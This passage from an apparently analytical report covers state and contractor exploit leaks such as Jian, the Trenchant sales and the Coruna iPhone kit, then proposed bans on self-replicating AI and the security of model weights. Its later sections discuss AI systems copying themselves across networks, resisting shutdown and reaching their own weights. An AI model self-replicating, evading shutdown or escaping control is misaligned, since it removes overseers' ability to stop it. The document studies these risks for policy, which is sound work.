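### Jian, a copy of an NSA exploit

Like Buckeye, APT31 is a Chinese group that used an NSA exploit before the Shadow Brokers published it. In *The Story of Jian* (2021), Itkin and Cohen of Check Point examined an exploit that Microsoft had attributed to APT31. They named it Jian and concluded that it was a copy of EpMe, an NSA exploit from 2013. The Shadow Brokers released EpMe in April 2017, but APT31 had been using its copy since at least 2015.

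Jian gives full control of a Windows computer to an attacker who already has an ordinary user's access to it. It cannot break into a computer from outside, so it would have been of little use in a worm. Buckeye seems to have rebuilt its exploit from recorded network traffic, whereas APT31 apparently had the NSA's program files. Itkin and Cohen could not say how APT31 got them. They thought the group might have captured the files during an NSA attack on a Chinese target, captured them on some other network that it was also watching, or broken into a server that the NSA used.

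The American defence company Lockheed Martin reported the flaw to Microsoft, which patched it in March 2017. Lockheed Martin's report suggests that APT31 had used the exploit against an American target, although neither company has named a victim. If so, the NSA, by keeping the flaw secret, left an American organisation open to attack with the agency's own code.

### An executive at Trenchant

Governments also buy exploits from companies. Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, finds zero-days and sells exploits for them to agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, joined one of the firms that became Trenchant by 2016 and rose to general manager.

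Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reconstructs Williams's crimes from court documents. In April 2022 he used the name John Taylor to approach Operation Zero, a Russian company that buys and resells exploits. He signed a contract for about $240,000 for the first tool. The later contracts closely resembled a legitimate supplier's, with one payment when the buyer had confirmed that the code worked and more if it kept working. In one case he promised at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

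Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet. In Washington and Sydney, Williams copied files from that network to a portable drive. He then moved them to his own computer and removed anything that pointed to him or the company. In October 2024, the month he became general manager, Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had one of its components. The company began an internal investigation and had Williams oversee the person running it. The investigation found that a former employee had connected an isolated device to the internet, but it found no other breach of the network.

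After Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, he sold the Russians at least one more tool. In June 2025, knowing that the FBI was investigating, he signed a contract for another $500,000. He confessed that August, when agents showed him their evidence.

According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams admitted stealing eight exploit components that Trenchant meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies. He pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him on 24 February 2026. He was due more than $4 million under the contracts and received at least $1.3 million.

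The same day, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, which it accused of reselling stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. Neither the Treasury nor the court documents identify that user, and nobody has said publicly what the tools could break into. Williams admitted that he had cost Trenchant $35 million. In May, Zero Day reported that the court had ordered him to pay $10 million to the company and its parent. These sums measure lost business. The court could not compensate people whose devices were attacked with the tools, because no one has identified the victims.

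His lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products, not classified government ones, and that he had sold those he thought least likely to cause harm. Prosecutors said the tools could have given access to millions of devices. Both sides had a stake in how dangerous the tools sounded, and the court heard the evidence about the damage in secret.

### Coruna and its three users

A week after the sentencing, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described a kit for breaking into iPhones that had passed through at least three sets of hands in a year. It contains 23 exploits, which combine into five complete chains. Attackers need a chain because iOS, the iPhone's operating system, has several layers of defence. The first exploit in a chain runs code in the web browser. Others defeat a check against tampering, escape the closed-off area where the browser runs and take control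 of the kernel. The kit identifies the phone's model and software, then sends the exploits that fit. Together, the chains cover iOS versions from 13.0 (September 2019) to 17.2.1 (December 2023).

Google first captured parts of the Coruna kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it against carefully chosen targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid the kit in many Ukrainian websites, including online shops and suppliers of industrial equipment, and delivered it only to selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial websites, which attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited them. Their payload searched for cryptocurrency wallets and for phrases such as "bank account" in the owner's notes. The criminals had installed a test version on one site, which exposed the developers'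 code names and let Google recover the whole kit.

Google Threat Intelligence Group could not establish how Coruna had passed from one user to the next, but thought its spread suggested a market in second-hand exploits. Apple had patched all the flaws before Google saw anyone use Coruna to attack them, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). Apple patched the newest browser flaw in January 2024, 13 months before Google first captured the kit. A tool can lose much of its value to a spy agency once the flaws are patched, because the agency's targets may keep their phones up to date, but it can still be worth buying for a thief who will attack anybody.

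The security company iVerify, which sells software for detecting such attacks, investigated the criminal campaign separately. One of its executives estimated in CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* that the campaign had affected at least 42,000 devices.

### Who built Coruna

Coruna's code is good evidence of where its developers had worked before. In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered a spying campaign, Operation Triangulation, on iPhones connected to its office network. Kaspersky's *Coruna* reports that one of the kit's five kernel exploits is an updated version of an exploit from that campaign. The other four are built from the same source code, and the developers wrote two of them after Kaspersky exposed the operation. The updated exploit checks for iPhone software on which it could no longer work, apparently because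 the developers rebuilt it together with the newer ones. Kaspersky (2026) was confident that the same author wrote the kernel exploits for Coruna and Operation Triangulation.

These findings make it unlikely that somebody assembled Coruna from exploits captured in the earlier campaign. Someone who had only captured the attacks would not normally have the developers' comments, their testing version and new exploits built on the old source code. The kit more probably came from the developers' own files or from a customer they had supplied.

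The evidence that the developers worked for the United States is weaker. Kaspersky does not name a state. The Russian government blamed Washington for Operation Triangulation, and the NSA declined to comment. iVerify (2026) said in its press release that it had "some evidence" of a leaked US government framework. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026), which has the same date, calls the United States "very likely" the builder but elsewhere lists American origin as a fact. Rocky Cole, an iVerify co-founder, pointed to similarities with tools that others had publicly attributed to the US government, and to jokes and remarks in the code that reminded him of American defence programmers. Google also noted that native English speakers had written the comments, but that would also fit a British or Australian developer.

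The most specific claim comes from two former L3Harris employees, who told TechCrunch anonymously that Trenchant had developed Coruna at least in part. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) treats this as settling the matter. Both knew the company's iPhone tools, so their account deserves some weight, but no document or named witness has confirmed it. Coruna was most likely made for an American government customer, though this has not been established.

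If they are right, Williams is an obvious suspect. He worked at Trenchant the whole time Coruna's developers were updating the kit, and he sold tools to a broker whose customers include the Russian government. A suspected Russian group was using Coruna by the summer of 2025. But no public court document mentions Coruna. Williams admitted stealing eight components, and the kit has 23 exploits, although one component could contain several of them. Google has not named the surveillance company whose customer used Coruna first. That customer might have bought it legitimately, and the leak could then have begun there rather than with Williams.

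### An "EternalBlue moment"

iVerify credits the journalist Andy Greenberg of WIRED with calling Coruna the "EternalBlue" moment for mobile security, and Cole made the same comparison to CyberScoop. The route is similar. A tool that was probably made for a government reached a rival state and then criminals, and they used it against people who had not installed an available patch. The summary also describes Coruna as the first state-made tool to fall into criminals' hands, which can be true only of phones. Criminals were using EternalBlue to generate cryptocurrency in 2017.

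Coruna infects an iPhone only when its owner opens a malicious page, and an infected phone does not search for others. The attackers therefore have to spend some effort or money to attract each new victim, whereas WannaCry spread by itself from the first infected machine. Coruna also came into mass use almost two years after Apple patched the newest browser flaw it uses, while WannaCry appeared two months after Microsoft's patch. Coruna fails on phones in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting with stricter security, and restarting an infected phone generally removes the spyware until the owner visits another malicious page.

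The number of victims could still grow, because attackers can use paid online advertisements to bring people to pages carrying such exploits. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes an operation that did this to iPhone owners. Between May and November 2026, Roshan and Stein linked it to more than 480 advertising domains and found that it had targeted over 47 countries. Some of the exploits belonged to the Coruna family and others to DarkSword, another iPhone kit. DarkSword's code reached the code-sharing site GitHub by accident, and by August seven or eight independent groups were using it (Antipov, 2026, *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub, уже используют семь-восемь независимых групп*).

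Antipov (2026) reported in *Шпионское ПО для iPhone больше не для шпионов. Три четверти заражений — работа обычных киберворов* that by November ordinary criminals accounted for three quarters of iPhone spyware infections. That share probably overstates the change, since a spy who attacks a few people is harder to detect than a thief who attacks many. Coruna resembles EternalBlue more in how it changed hands than in the damage it caused. EternalBlue's worst effects came within eleven weeks of its publication and stopped work at hospitals and factories. Coruna has mostly led to thefts from individuals, which were continuing months after the kit became public.

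### Leaks from other countries

American agencies are prominent among the known cases partly because American courts, journalists and senators publish so much about them, but other governments have lost tools too. In October 2019 the NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that Turla, a Russian espionage group, had broken into Iranian hackers' systems and taken over their tools, including two called Neuron and Nautilus. British officials said Turla had used Iranian tools and infrastructure to break into organisations in at least 20 countries. The Iranians almost certainly did not know that Turla was using their tools.

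Companies outside the United States have had similar losses. In 2015 a hacker published the internal files of Hacking Team, an Italian firm that sold spyware to governments. In 2020 Kaspersky found that somebody, probably a Chinese-speaking group, had adapted the firm's code for hiding spyware in the software that starts a computer, and had used it to infect two known victims. In 2024 Google reported that suspected Russian government hackers had attacked visitors to Mongolian government websites with exploits identical or very similar to those of the commercial spyware makers Intellexa and NSO Group. Google did not know how the hackers had obtained them.

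| Tool | Original holder | Way out | Later users | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault 7 files | CIA | An employee copied backups in 2016 | WikiLeaks, then unknown users of Hive | Hundreds of millions of dollars in costs to the CIA |
| EpMe, copied as Jian | NSA | Copied by 2015, probably during or after an attack | APT31, a Chinese group | Unknown, possibly an attack on an American target |
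| Eight exploit components | Trenchant | An executive sold them from 2022 to 2025 | Operation Zero and at least one other buyer | $35 million loss to the company, other victims unknown |
| Coruna | Unconfirmed, probably a supplier to the US government | Unknown | A surveillance company's customer, suspected Russian spies, criminals in China | At least 42,000 devices, by iVerify's estimate |
| Neuron and Nautilus | Iranian state-linked hackers | Russian hackers broke in | Turla | Part of a campaign in at least 20 countries |
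| Firmware spyware | Hacking Team | A hacker published it in 2015 | Probably a Chinese-speaking group | Two known infections |
| Phone exploits | Intellexa and NSO Group | Unknown | Suspected Russian government hackers | Unknown number of visitors to Mongolian websites |

The rows are not all independent, because Coruna may include some of the components that Williams sold.

Nobody can calculate a leak rate from these cases, because governments keep secret how many tools they and their suppliers have held. Seven leaks would be 7 per cent of 100 comparable collections held in this period, but less than 1 per cent of 1,000. The count of leaks is also incomplete. The public learned of these seven when somebody published the files, a prosecutor brought charges or a security company caught the new user. A foreign agency that steals an exploit and uses it sparingly may go undetected.

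Some leaks took months or years to discover, even for the tools' owners. The CIA discovered its loss after about 11 months, when WikiLeaks published the files. Trenchant learned 30 months after Williams's first sale that a component had leaked, and Check Point identified Jian as a copy at least six years after APT31 began using it. These examples include only leaks that someone eventually found, so the typical delay across all leaks could be much longer.

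The cases do show that states and their suppliers have lost tools repeatedly, in several countries and by different routes, so the EternalBlue leak was not an exception. The damage it caused was unusual, and depended on a finished exploit, suitable for a worm, becoming freely available to everyone while many machines were still unpatched.

### Contractors and the circle of access

The state exemption benefits contractors even where the law does not name them, because it lets the agencies they supply use exploits lawfully. Trenchant could legally develop and sell its tools, but Williams committed a crime by taking them to a different customer.

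Outsourcing increases the number of people who can steal a tool. The company that wrote an exploit has a copy, as does each agency that buys it, and Trenchant sold to agencies in five countries. The company had staff in Washington, Sydney and London, and its general manager had access to all its products. Employees also learn through their work how much other buyers would pay for their tools. A high salary did not stop Williams, who earned more than $2.25 million from his job during the years he was selling exploits.

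Other governments face the same problem. In February 2024 somebody posted on GitHub hundreds of internal files from I-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for the country's police and intelligence services. The files were mainly chats, contracts and product descriptions. They embarrassed the company and its customers but gave other hackers little code they could run.

Schulte, however, worked directly for the CIA, and his unit's security seems to have been worse than Trenchant's. Moving all development inside agencies would remove the commercial sales staff and some of the copies, but the same programmers would probably do the work and still have portable drives to copy tools onto. It could also increase the number of tools, if five allied agencies each wrote an exploit that they now buy from one supplier.

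Contractors are harder to oversee in one respect, because the US government's review of secret flaws can exclude those that an agency holds under a non-disclosure agreement. Officials may therefore never consider whether a purchased exploit is too dangerous to keep. A supplier also has a reason to keep quiet about a theft, because it could lose customers if the news got out. Trenchant did give the FBI its findings within weeks, but the thief had overseen the investigation that produced them.

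## Proposed bans on self-replicating AI and whom they bind, 2024 to 2026

The proposals that address AI replication most directly come from scientists and campaigners and have no legal force. Most of the laws and bills that legislators have written address it only indirectly, and very few clearly apply to a government's own programme.

### Human approval as the test

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on the most serious risks from AI. They agreed on a short list of red lines that no AI system should cross. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covered both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The scientists wanted domestic regulators to enforce the red lines and asked governments to register the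 most advanced models.

In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society took up the idea in a larger campaign that they manage. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) has more than 300 prominent signatories, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, who want governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The campaign's website gives self-replication as an example of a possible red line, although the call does not mention it. Governments would forbid anyone to build or release an AI system that could copy itself, or make itself much more capable, "without explicit human authorization". The organisers present this ban as the consensus of senior Chinese and American scientists. They endorse no particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

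The campaign's account of its progress up to mid-2026 lists six workshops in five countries and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty, but no agreement between governments. Loss of control over AI was one of six risks that participants raised at every workshop.

### What an official could authorise

If an intelligence agency built an AI system that breaks into computers and installs copies of itself, and a minister signed an order to release it, a human would have explicitly authorised the replication. The campaign's wording does not specify who that human must be, how many copies one signature may cover, or whether the owners of the computers have to agree. British ministers can already approve a whole class of hacking operations abroad with a single authorisation, which a government lawyer could use as a model. A state could therefore release a self-replicating system and claim,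 with some justification, that it had respected the red line.

The same words can be read more strictly, because the example prohibits systems that are *capable* of replicating without authorisation. A program that spreads by itself normally cannot check whether the person who started it had permission, so the agency's system would be illegal even with the minister's signature, because it would work just as well without one. A treaty would have to define authorisation. Whoever launches such a system has in some sense authorised it, so a loose enough reading would allow a thief to launch a stolen copy, which the campaigners cannot have meant.

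The Beijing statement restricts states more, because it requires human assistance as well as approval. A system that a minister releases once and that then spreads on its own has approval but no assistance. To comply, the agency would have to involve a person in making the copies, so the system would no longer be self-replicating in the sense used here. The campaign's version left out "assistance", though probably not to help intelligence agencies.

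Both texts respond to the worry that an AI system might escape human control, and requiring human approval addresses that worry fairly well. It also keeps ordinary computing legal. Companies that offer AI services online automatically start more copies of a model when demand rises, following rules set by their engineers, and a ban without any exception could prohibit this. A narrower exception would let an AI system copy itself only onto computers whose owners have agreed. A spy agency's worm would violate that rule no matter who had approved it. But the agency could still build the worm and store it on its own machines, as the CIA did with hacking tools that were later stolen.

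### Red lines aimed at governments

The campaigners have a good reply to the charge that they overlooked states. Several of their other examples concern things mainly governments do, such as giving AI systems control over nuclear launches, deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and using AI for mass surveillance. The organisers also suggest an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check that AI systems "from any company or country" respect the agreed lines.

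Another of the campaign's examples, which it calls the termination principle, may be enough to bind state agencies. Governments would prohibit the development of AI systems that nobody can immediately shut down once meaningful human control is lost, with no exception for authorised systems. An AI worm running on thousands of foreign computers would be very hard to shut down at once, so an agency that built one would probably violate the principle even if it had approval to release it.

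But these are separate examples on a website, and diplomats may accept one and drop another. If a treaty explicitly restricted states' use of nuclear weapons and surveillance but prohibited only "unauthorised" replication, a government could argue that the drafters deliberately chose not to bind states on replication. The text that signatories endorsed, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, does not settle this either. It would hold "all advanced AI providers" accountable to shared thresholds, but an agency that builds a system for its own use may not count as a provider.

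### Exemptions written into European law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks these models pose, but it does not ban self-replicating AI. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, list models "making copies of themselves" among those risks.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to any type of entity, so it covers contractors as well as agencies. The American computer-crime exemption is narrower because it covers only agencies and requires the activity to be lawfully authorised.

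The recitals give two main reasons for the exemption. Under the EU's treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, so the EU had limited power to legislate on it. The drafters also considered international law a more suitable framework for military AI, especially when it involves lethal force. Both reasons have some weight, but the exemption grew during the negotiations. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes. Member state governments then added defence and national security, which suggests they wanted more freedom than the Commission had thought necessary.

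Civil-liberties groups objected that governments could avoid the Act by classifying policing or border-control systems as national security. The recitals partly address this objection, because a system made for military use comes under the Act if somebody later uses it for civilian or police purposes. This rule would help little after a leak. If criminals obtained a self-replicating system from a defence ministry, the Act could apply to what they did with it, but would have placed no duties on the ministry while it built and stored the system.

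The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. It commits its parties to ensure that AI systems are compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it applies primarily to public authorities. But Article 3 exempts most military and intelligence programmes. It excludes national defence entirely, in line with the Council of Europe's founding statute. It also does not require parties to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that they respect international law and their own democratic institutions.

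Article 3 also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. A state laboratory could therefore develop a self-replicating system outside the convention even if its work was unrelated to defence. Critics of the convention focused on surveillance and on how lightly it binds private companies. The research exclusion may matter as much for leaks as the security exclusion, because someone can steal a system before it is ever used.

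### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most sweeping of the American bills on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human performance in most areas or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

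It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Afterwards, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The threshold measures the computing used in training, so a model trained with less would fall outside the pause even if it could copy itself.

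The sponsors' summaries do not mention self-replication by name, but they list related abilities. In the September press release, reprinted by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar says the bill would immediately halt AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as ignoring shutdown commands and "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". The word "unauthorized" raises the same problem as in the campaigners' red line, because an intelligence agency's attacks are normally authorised.

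Whether the ban would apply to the government itself is less clear. Sanders and Casar write in their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. Neither that page nor the press release defines "entity" or mentions federal agencies or contractors. Contractors are companies, so they would seem to be covered unless the bill exempts government work. Coverage of agencies is more doubtful, because American courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government unless the text shows otherwise. The Supreme Court relied on that presumption in 2019 when it decided that the Postal Service was not a "person" entitled to use certain procedures for challenging patents. "Entity" is broader and might overcome the presumption.

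The penalties were evidently written with companies in mind. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes prison terms of up to 20 years for certain company decision-makers and for unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break the law. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets. Sanders and Casar call this the "corporate death penalty", and it is hard to see how a court could impose it on the NSA. They compare the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But the American law against making nuclear weapons exempts the government's own programme, so the comparison gives little reason to hope that the bill binds the state.

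However, a secret federal project would be hard to reconcile with the sponsors' stated aim. Casar wants international agreements so that "no one, anywhere" builds AI too powerful for humans to control, and the bill would make such agreements American policy. The United States could hardly ask China to stop a state programme while running one itself. If the sponsors intend to bind federal agencies, they could make this clear by naming them in the bill.

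The bill is unlikely to pass soon. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Tom's Guide reported in the autumn that the bill was still in committee.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, a narrower bill that would not ban any kind of AI. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability after finding that a serious incident had occurred. A company that disobeyed could be fined up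 to $20 million a day.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines a loss-of-control scenario to include a system that gains access to its own model weights without its developer's or operator's authorisation. This comes close to covering self-replication, because an AI would normally need access to its weights before it could copy itself elsewhere. If an operator gave a system its weights and told it to spread, the system would not meet this part of the definition. It would also not meet the bill's general test for loss of control, which is that a system pursues a goal its operator had not intended.

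Government programmes fall outside the bill's definition of a covered entity. To be covered, an entity must operate the system, offer it to third parties through an online service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An intelligence agency that trained a model for its own use would meet only the first condition. The bill neither names federal agencies nor expressly exempts them.

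The Secretary would revise the definition of a covered entity every year, and would have to consider the need to include those whose work could advance AI for national security, including cybersecurity. A revision could extend the definition to smaller defence contractors, but probably not to the agencies, because the bill separately exempts anyone who operates a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, and the Secretary cannot remove that exemption.

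The bill would still cover a large AI company that also sold its model to the government. But if an agency ran a copy of the model on its own classified computers, the company might have no way to switch that copy off, and the bill does not address this case. A developer would face a similar problem if a system had already copied itself onto other people's machines, since cutting off its own customers is far easier than reaching a stranger's computer.

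Rep. Ted Lieu argued that Congress needed to pass the "AI Kill Switch" bill in 2026, and that recent break-ins by AI systems at other companies had made it more urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 6 August 2026).

### Limits on the Defense Department

By contrast, Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would apply only to the Defense Department. The department could not use AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, or to monitor or target people in the United States without an individual legal basis. It also could not let autonomous weapons use lethal force without appropriate human judgement and supervision. These limits would bind the NSA, which is part of the department.

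The Secretary of Defense could waive only the restriction on autonomous weapons, for up to a year at a time, and could not delegate the decision. The Secretary would have to certify to Congress that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver, and that the weapon was no more likely than a trained human operator to act against its commander's intent. Congress would receive notice within five days, with the reasons for the waiver and a description of the safeguards. This is still an exemption by authorisation, but it expires and the department must justify it to Congress.

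The bill does not address self-replication. It restricts only what the Defense Department uses AI for, so the department could develop and store systems that it was forbidden to use. Section 1030 of the American criminal code has the same weakness for exploits. The bill would not affect the CIA, which is not part of the Defense Department. It does show that legislators can write a prohibition addressed directly to a military department in a few pages.

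Like the other two bills, Slotkin's will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

### A treaty that would bind its parties

A national law can bind a government's agencies, but that government can usually persuade its legislature to change the law. In a treaty, states make commitments to one another. In November 2025, the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published a draft international agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that agree not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from doing so.

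The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Sanders's bill. Because the parties could not be expected to trust one another, they would have to gather their specialised AI chips in known facilities where inspectors could monitor their use. They would also restrict research that could make powerful AI cheaper to build. A minister's approval would not exempt a state programme, because the other parties would be entitled to object even if the programme was legal in its own country.

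This solves the authorisation problem for very large training runs, but only partly for self-replicating AI. A state might build a replicating system by adapting an existing model, which could take far less computing power than the draft prohibits. The inspections would also be hardest to arrange at military and intelligence sites, where a government has the most to hide. The draft is a research group's proposal, and no state has signed it.

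| Text | Legal status | Self-replication | A government's own programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Scientists' recommendation, March 2024 | Prohibited without human approval and assistance | Not mentioned |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Campaign, September 2025 | An example, limited to replication without human authorisation | Arguably free if an official authorises it |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024 | Listed as a risk that some suppliers must assess | Exempt if exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
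| Council of Europe convention | Open for signature since September 2024 | Not mentioned | Defence excluded, national security optional |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee in autumn 2026 | Not named in the sponsors' summaries | Contractors apparently bound, agencies uncertain |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Covered only in part, as loss of control | Outside the definition of a covered entity |
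| AI Guardrails Act | Introduced in 2026 | Not mentioned | Defense Department bound on other uses |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Research proposal, November 2025 | Limited indirectly, through computing and research | Bound |

### Why a government might want an exemption

The military argument for self-replicating AI is that it could spread through an enemy's networks faster than human operators could direct it, and keep working after its owners lost contact with it. A government that expected an enemy to have such a weapon might want its own as a deterrent. Even Slotkin's bill, which restricts the military, opens with a statement that the United States must "aggressively adopt" AI in its armed forces to maintain its military preeminence.

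Deterrence is a weak reason for a government to have its own AI worm, because the government can threaten to answer an attack by one with sanctions, ordinary hacking or conventional force. The properties that make such a worm attractive as a weapon would also make it hard to confine to the enemy's networks or to recall. NotPetya, for example, spread beyond Ukraine.

Research on defences is a stronger reason for an exemption. People who want to detect and stop self-replicating AI need to know how it finds computers, how quickly it spreads and what interrupts it, and they may not be able to learn this without building one. NCC Group's harmless rebuild of NotPetya is a precedent. Intelligence agencies also know things about foreign hacking that universities and companies do not, so a ban that stopped their research could leave everybody less prepared.

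But this justifies an exemption for a particular activity, and a government could grant it to outside researchers on the same terms. The AI Kill Switch Act already has a similar exemption, which excludes events during red-teaming from what counts as an incident. The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment to find a system's flaws and risks. A ban on self-replicating AI could permit such tests for anyone who met the conditions, with limits on the system's abilities and a duty to destroy it afterwards, so the military would not be allowed to keep a finished weapon.

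The hardest argument to answer is that rivals might not comply. Compliance would be harder to verify than it is for missiles, which inspectors can count, because model weights are a file that a state could copy and hide on a few machines. If the United States gave up its programme and China secretly kept one, American agencies would have less experience with the technology and perhaps no means of responding in kind. Competition with China already shapes the American debate. Tom's Guide expects the Trump administration's emphasis on competitiveness to be one of the largest obstacles to the international agreements that Sanders and Casar want.

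How much this matters depends on what a state would lose by complying with a ban when others don't. If a self-replicating system is mainly useful for attack, a country that gives it up can still patch its software, study the threat in controlled tests and retaliate in other ways. It would lose more if only another self-replicating system could find and remove a hostile one quickly enough, though nobody has publicly shown that to be true. A government that believed it would have good reason to refuse a ban without inspections, and some reason to refuse even an inspected one.

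Companies can also restrict a government's use of AI where no law does. The Global Call's organisers point out that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department. A supplier could likewise refuse to let an agency use its model for self-replication, but an agency with its own model or another willing supplier would not have to accept that condition.

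## Whether an exempt state AI programme would leak in the same way

The argument that an exempt AI programme would repeat the history of EternalBlue has five steps. A state exempt from a ban builds a self-replicating AI system. It fails to keep the system to itself. Outsiders can run what they get, defenders are not ready for it, and the copies spread. No published author appears to make this whole argument about bans on self-replicating AI, so it has to be assembled from work on the security of model weights, tests of AI replication and the record of leaked exploits.

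No government has acknowledged having such a system, so any claim that a state would build one is a prediction. But Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a study for the research group Palisade Research, point out that hackers aligned with states have reasons to want one. It could gather intelligence, for example, or keep a foothold in a network while defenders tried to remove it. An agency could also adapt a company's existing model, which would cost far less than training its own. An exempt agency would be in a similar position to the NSA when it built EternalBlue, since no law forbade that work.

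### An exploit and a file of weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) reports that the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, take up terabytes. Sending one terabyte at 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours, while sending an exploit of a few megabytes takes less than a second. Anyone watching the outgoing traffic therefore has most of a day to notice the theft of a model, but almost no chance of noticing the exploit by its size.

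This protection is weaker than it looks. At 10 gigabits a second, which many data centres can manage, the terabyte takes 13 minutes to transfer. Useful models can also be much smaller. The largest model that Air and colleagues had AI agents copy between machines was about 119 gigabytes, which would take less than three hours to transfer at the slower speed. An insider with a portable drive doesn't need the network. Even the lowest estimate of what Joshua Schulte took from the CIA, 180 gigabytes, is about 50% more than the size of that model.

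| | An exploit such as EternalBlue | The weights of a large AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A few megabytes at most | About a hundred gigabytes to several terabytes |
| Hardware needed | An ordinary computer | One or more AI processors, though small models need less |
| Skill needed | Little, once somebody has packaged it | Some, although AI agents can now do much of the setting up |
| Useful life | Long while secret, then shorter as owners install the patch | No fixed end, but newer models overtake it |
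| Remedy | A patch, on each machine that installs it | None that reaches the copies |

The biggest difference is that a patch disarms an exploit on every machine that installs it, but no patch recalls copied weights. Software makers can fix the flaws that a self-replicating system uses to break in, but the system may be able to find others. Developers also cannot recall open-weight models once people have downloaded them. The UK government's AI Security Institute notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that defenders cannot patch weaknesses in a model they no longer host.

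Stolen weights lose some of their value over time. Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, an opinion piece by a security specialist at Vanderbilt University, puts open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, a stolen model might be exceptional for a year and then ordinary. But by then many more people would have similar models, so the thief's loss of advantage would not make anyone else safer.

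### Keeping the weights in

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and staff at the leading AI companies. The researchers listed ways of stealing model weights and asked how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded state operations. The list has 38 methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The feasibility scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts sometimes disagreed strongly. The scores indicate what each class of attacker could probably do but don't give a yearly rate of theft.

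The study also defined five levels of security. Only the highest, Security Level 5, could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have begun to write detailed requirements for that level. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their task force wants AI companies to be able to reach the level by 2028 or 2029, so it evidently does not think they can yet.

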